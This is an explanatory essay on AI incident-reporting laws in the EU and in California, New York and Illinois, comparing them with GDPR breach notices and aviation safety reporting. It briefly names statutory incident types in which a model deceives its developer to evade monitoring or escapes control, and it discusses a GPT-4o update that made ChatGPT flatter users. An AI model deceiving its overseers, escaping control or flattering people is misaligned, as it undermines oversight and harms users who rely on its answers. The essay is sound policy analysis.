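*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within a fixed number of days after learning of the incident. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

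ChatGPT and similar assistants usually aren't high-risk systems, but the models behind them can fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

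California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost identical definitions. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers of "frontier models", which means models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

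- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

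A risk is "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
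|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach | 72 hours for the authority; no undue delay for individuals | Data protection authority; individuals if their risk is high | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; for some systems, the AI Office | Mostly left to national law |
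| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that has systemic risk | No undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
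| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too.

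The deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That leaves a company less room to delay notice by prolonging its investigation.

### Whether anyone has to tell the people affected

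None of these AI incident rules requires a company or an authority to tell the people affected. Under Article 73, the authority that receives a report must notify the European Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. For example, if a faulty hiring system rejected a woman because of her ethnicity, all of these bodies could learn of it without anyone telling her.

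The American reports are confidential. AGORA's text of SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, on the grounds that releasing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. New York and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have similar exemptions. Members of the public may report incidents in all three states, but they will receive only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

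New York's new office may consider further publication rules, including for information after a critical safety incident. That could lead to public notices, but the law doesn't require any.

Most affected people also cannot enforce the reporting duties themselves. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws. California has no such express ban, but only its Attorney General can seek the penalties. Someone harmed by a model might still sue under other laws, but would first have to find out that the model was involved.

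People have a stronger right to be told about an AI incident when it is also a data breach. If a fault showed one customer's conversations to another, GDPR could require the company to notify the first customer. If the company's AI gave that same customer bad medical advice for a month, these AI rules would not require the company to tell her, even if the advice did her more harm.

### Three events under these definitions

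Three of the changes described earlier are useful tests of these laws: the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. The first two happened in 2025, before the state laws took effect, so the question is whether the same events would be reportable under the current definitions.

| Event | GDPR | State laws | AI Act |
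|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt change | No | No | Probably not |
| GPT-4o flattery | No | No | Only if it led to serious harm |
| Fable 5 hidden limit | No | No | Almost certainly not |

GDPR is easy to rule out, because none of the three is known to have exposed or damaged personal data.

The state laws don't cover the Grok edit, though it seems the closest fit because somebody changed the system without permission. The edit changed the prompt, and the laws' definition covers only the weights. Even if an intruder had retrained Grok to promote the same conspiracy theory, the incident would have been reportable only if someone had died or been injured.

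Draft guidance from the European Commission counts "unexpected behaviors" and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Grok's replies about South Africa would easily qualify as unexpected behaviour, but they would also have to lead to one of the listed harms. The most plausible is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. One could argue that Grok's antisemitic posts that July led to such a breach, since some of them might break laws against hate speech. It is harder to argue that an irrelevant paragraph about South Africa in an answer about a baseball player's salary did so.

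OpenAI made the GPT-4o update deliberately, though it didn't intend the flattery, so nobody had tampered with the model. The model also didn't deceive OpenAI to escape its controls. Under the AI Act, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on what happened to individual users. For example, a man might have told ChatGPT that he had stopped taking his heart medication, received warm praise, and ended up in hospital. If a link between the update and his hospitalization was reasonably likely, this could be serious harm to his health, and OpenAI might have to report it.

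But OpenAI would first have to hear about it. The man would have no reason to mention ChatGPT to his doctor, let alone an update, unless somebody had told him that the model had been flattering people that week. Incident reporting depends partly on affected people connecting the harm with the change, which they can't do if they don't know about the change.

The definitions may also miss small harms to many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update led one in every 10,000 of 100 million users to make a decision that cost €500. Together, those 10,000 people would lose €5 million. No single loss is likely to count as serious harm to property, and it is unclear whether a regulator would add the losses together.

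SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. The law's fourth kind of critical safety incident involves a model that deceives its developer, but in this case the developer had hidden a restriction from its users. The restriction wasn't a malfunction either, because it worked as Anthropic had designed it.

Another part of SB 53 comes closer. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. A system card can serve as this report. If the hidden limit counted as such a restriction, Anthropic's description of it in Fable 5's system card may well have met the requirement. A researcher who received a weakened answer would still not have been notified, because the requirement covers what a company publishes about a model, not what it tells people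 about individual answers.

The stroke patient's deterioration would fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices, because Article 73 limits reports on AI in medical devices to incidents involving fundamental rights. A regulator might find the updated tool through those rules, but they would require evidence that the tool had contributed to the harm, and the registrar didn't know the tool had changed.

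### Whether breach notices reduce harm

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of data-breach laws, relied on US states having adopted them at different times. It compared how the number of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission changed between 2002 and 2009 in states that adopted a law and in states that hadn't yet done so. For example, if complaints rose by 4 percent in states without a law and fell by 2 percent in states that had just passed one, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 6 percentage points. The method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

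One study found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The effect is modest and applies only to thefts that began with a breach. The result is also somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

Complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never file one. A breach letter might prompt more people to complain, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. But many states gave people the right to freeze their credit files around the same time, which could have made breach laws look more effective.

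*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) used data from 2005 to 2017 and also found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. Every state has had a breach law since 2018, so researchers can no longer compare states with and without one. Aniket Kesari, a legal scholar, objects to treating the laws as a single policy, because some also require notice to regulators or allow private lawsuits. These features, rather than the notification letters, may make a law work.

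Many people never learn that their data was stolen. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people breaches that had exposed information linked to their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74 percent of these breaches. Some of the companies may never have sent letters, so the figure measures how well news of breaches reaches people more than how many letters they ignore.

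People who find out about an incident often do little in response. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) used records of volunteers' actual passwords, which are more reliable than people's memories. In a small sample of 63 volunteers with an account at a site that had announced a breach, 33 percent changed their password there, and only 13 percent did so within three months.

People seem readier to act when a notice makes the action easy. In a 2016 RAND survey, 62 percent of Americans who remembered receiving a breach notice said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. In a 2019 Google study, a browser extension warned people when they logged in with a password that was already circulating among criminals, and about a quarter of the warnings led to a new password. These figures cover different groups and different actions, so they can't establish which method works best, but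 both notices gave people one clear thing to do. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 breach notices and found many of them hard to read, with long lists of advice and little indication of what to do first.

Since so few people act on the letters, the fall in identity theft may come partly from companies that improved their security to avoid sending them. Romanosky and his co-authors discuss this possibility, but their data can't separate the two effects. This effect would matter for AI, because a company that had to tell millions of people about a faulty update would have a strong reason to test the next one properly, even if hardly anyone read the notice. No comparable study of AI incident laws exists yet, and confidential reports will make one difficult.

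### Reasons for delay and confidentiality

Companies and regulators give three main reasons for not immediately telling the public about an incident: an attack may still be going on, the investigation may be incomplete, and publicity may discourage people from reporting.

If the shop announces the theft while the intruder still has access, he may destroy evidence or take more data before the shop can lock him out. According to GDPR's preamble, early disclosure can also hamper a police investigation, and many US states let the police ask for a delay. An AI company that has just learned of a way around its biology filter has a similar reason to close the gap before describing it. These risks justify a delay of days or weeks, but not keeping a report secret for years after the company has fixed the problem.

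An incomplete investigation is a weaker reason for silence, because a company can warn people before it understands the cause. GDPR lets a company give the authority information in stages, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. In August 2025, while Anthropic was still looking for the faults in Claude, it could have told users, "Some answers may be worse than usual. We don't know why yet, so check anything important." But users often complain that a model has got worse when nothing has changed, and they would soon ignore a provider that issued a warning after every complaint. A provider therefore needs some evidence of a fault before it warns people.

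Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authority. A company that rushes to restore an old version should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and its settings. The rule is no reason to delay warning users, because a warning doesn't alter the system.

Aviation provides the best case for confidentiality. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. NASA has run such a system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send it accounts of their mistakes and near misses,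 and NASA removes their names before publishing a selection in a searchable database. The captain whose 737 dropped out of its heading mode in 2007 used the system.

The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how often a problem occurs, but it shows researchers and other pilots what kinds of problems exist.

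NASA hides who made the report but publishes much of what happened, whereas the new laws in California, New York and Illinois withhold individual reports and release only anonymous, combined information. Another developer might learn, for instance, that two models had deceived their developers in the past year, but not how.

Anonymity would also be harder to achieve for AI companies than for pilots. A report that a 737 drifted off course could have come from any of thousands of crews. Few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an incident would often identify the one responsible. This is a reason to be careful with technical details, but it also makes a promise of anonymity less valuable to these companies than to pilots.

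Companies have a legal duty to report incidents and face fines if they don't, whereas a pilot chooses whether to contact NASA. Publicity could still lead a company to interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as possible. Regulators can reduce that temptation without keeping reports secret. In the EU, for example, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The case for confidentiality is much stronger for individual employees, who may risk their jobs by reporting that their company has hidden a fault. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation and requires large developers to let them report dangers anonymously within the company.

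Most mode changes involve no attacker, so very little of this applies to them. Nobody could have exploited a warning that GPT-4o was flattering people, and users could have protected themselves by being more sceptical. The same is true of warnings about a router that sends questions to the wrong server or a prompt that makes answers too short. A company may fear embarrassment or lost customers, but those fears also give it a reason to prevent the next fault.

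Faults that weaken a safety filter are an exception. If an update accidentally switched off the filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, a public notice would alert attackers while they could still exploit the fault. The company should repair the filter first, report the fault to the authorities if the law requires it, and tell the public afterwards. But if the fault makes the filter too strict, so that it sends harmless medical questions to a weaker model, attackers gain almost nothing from a notice, and the patients who asked those questions need to know straight away.
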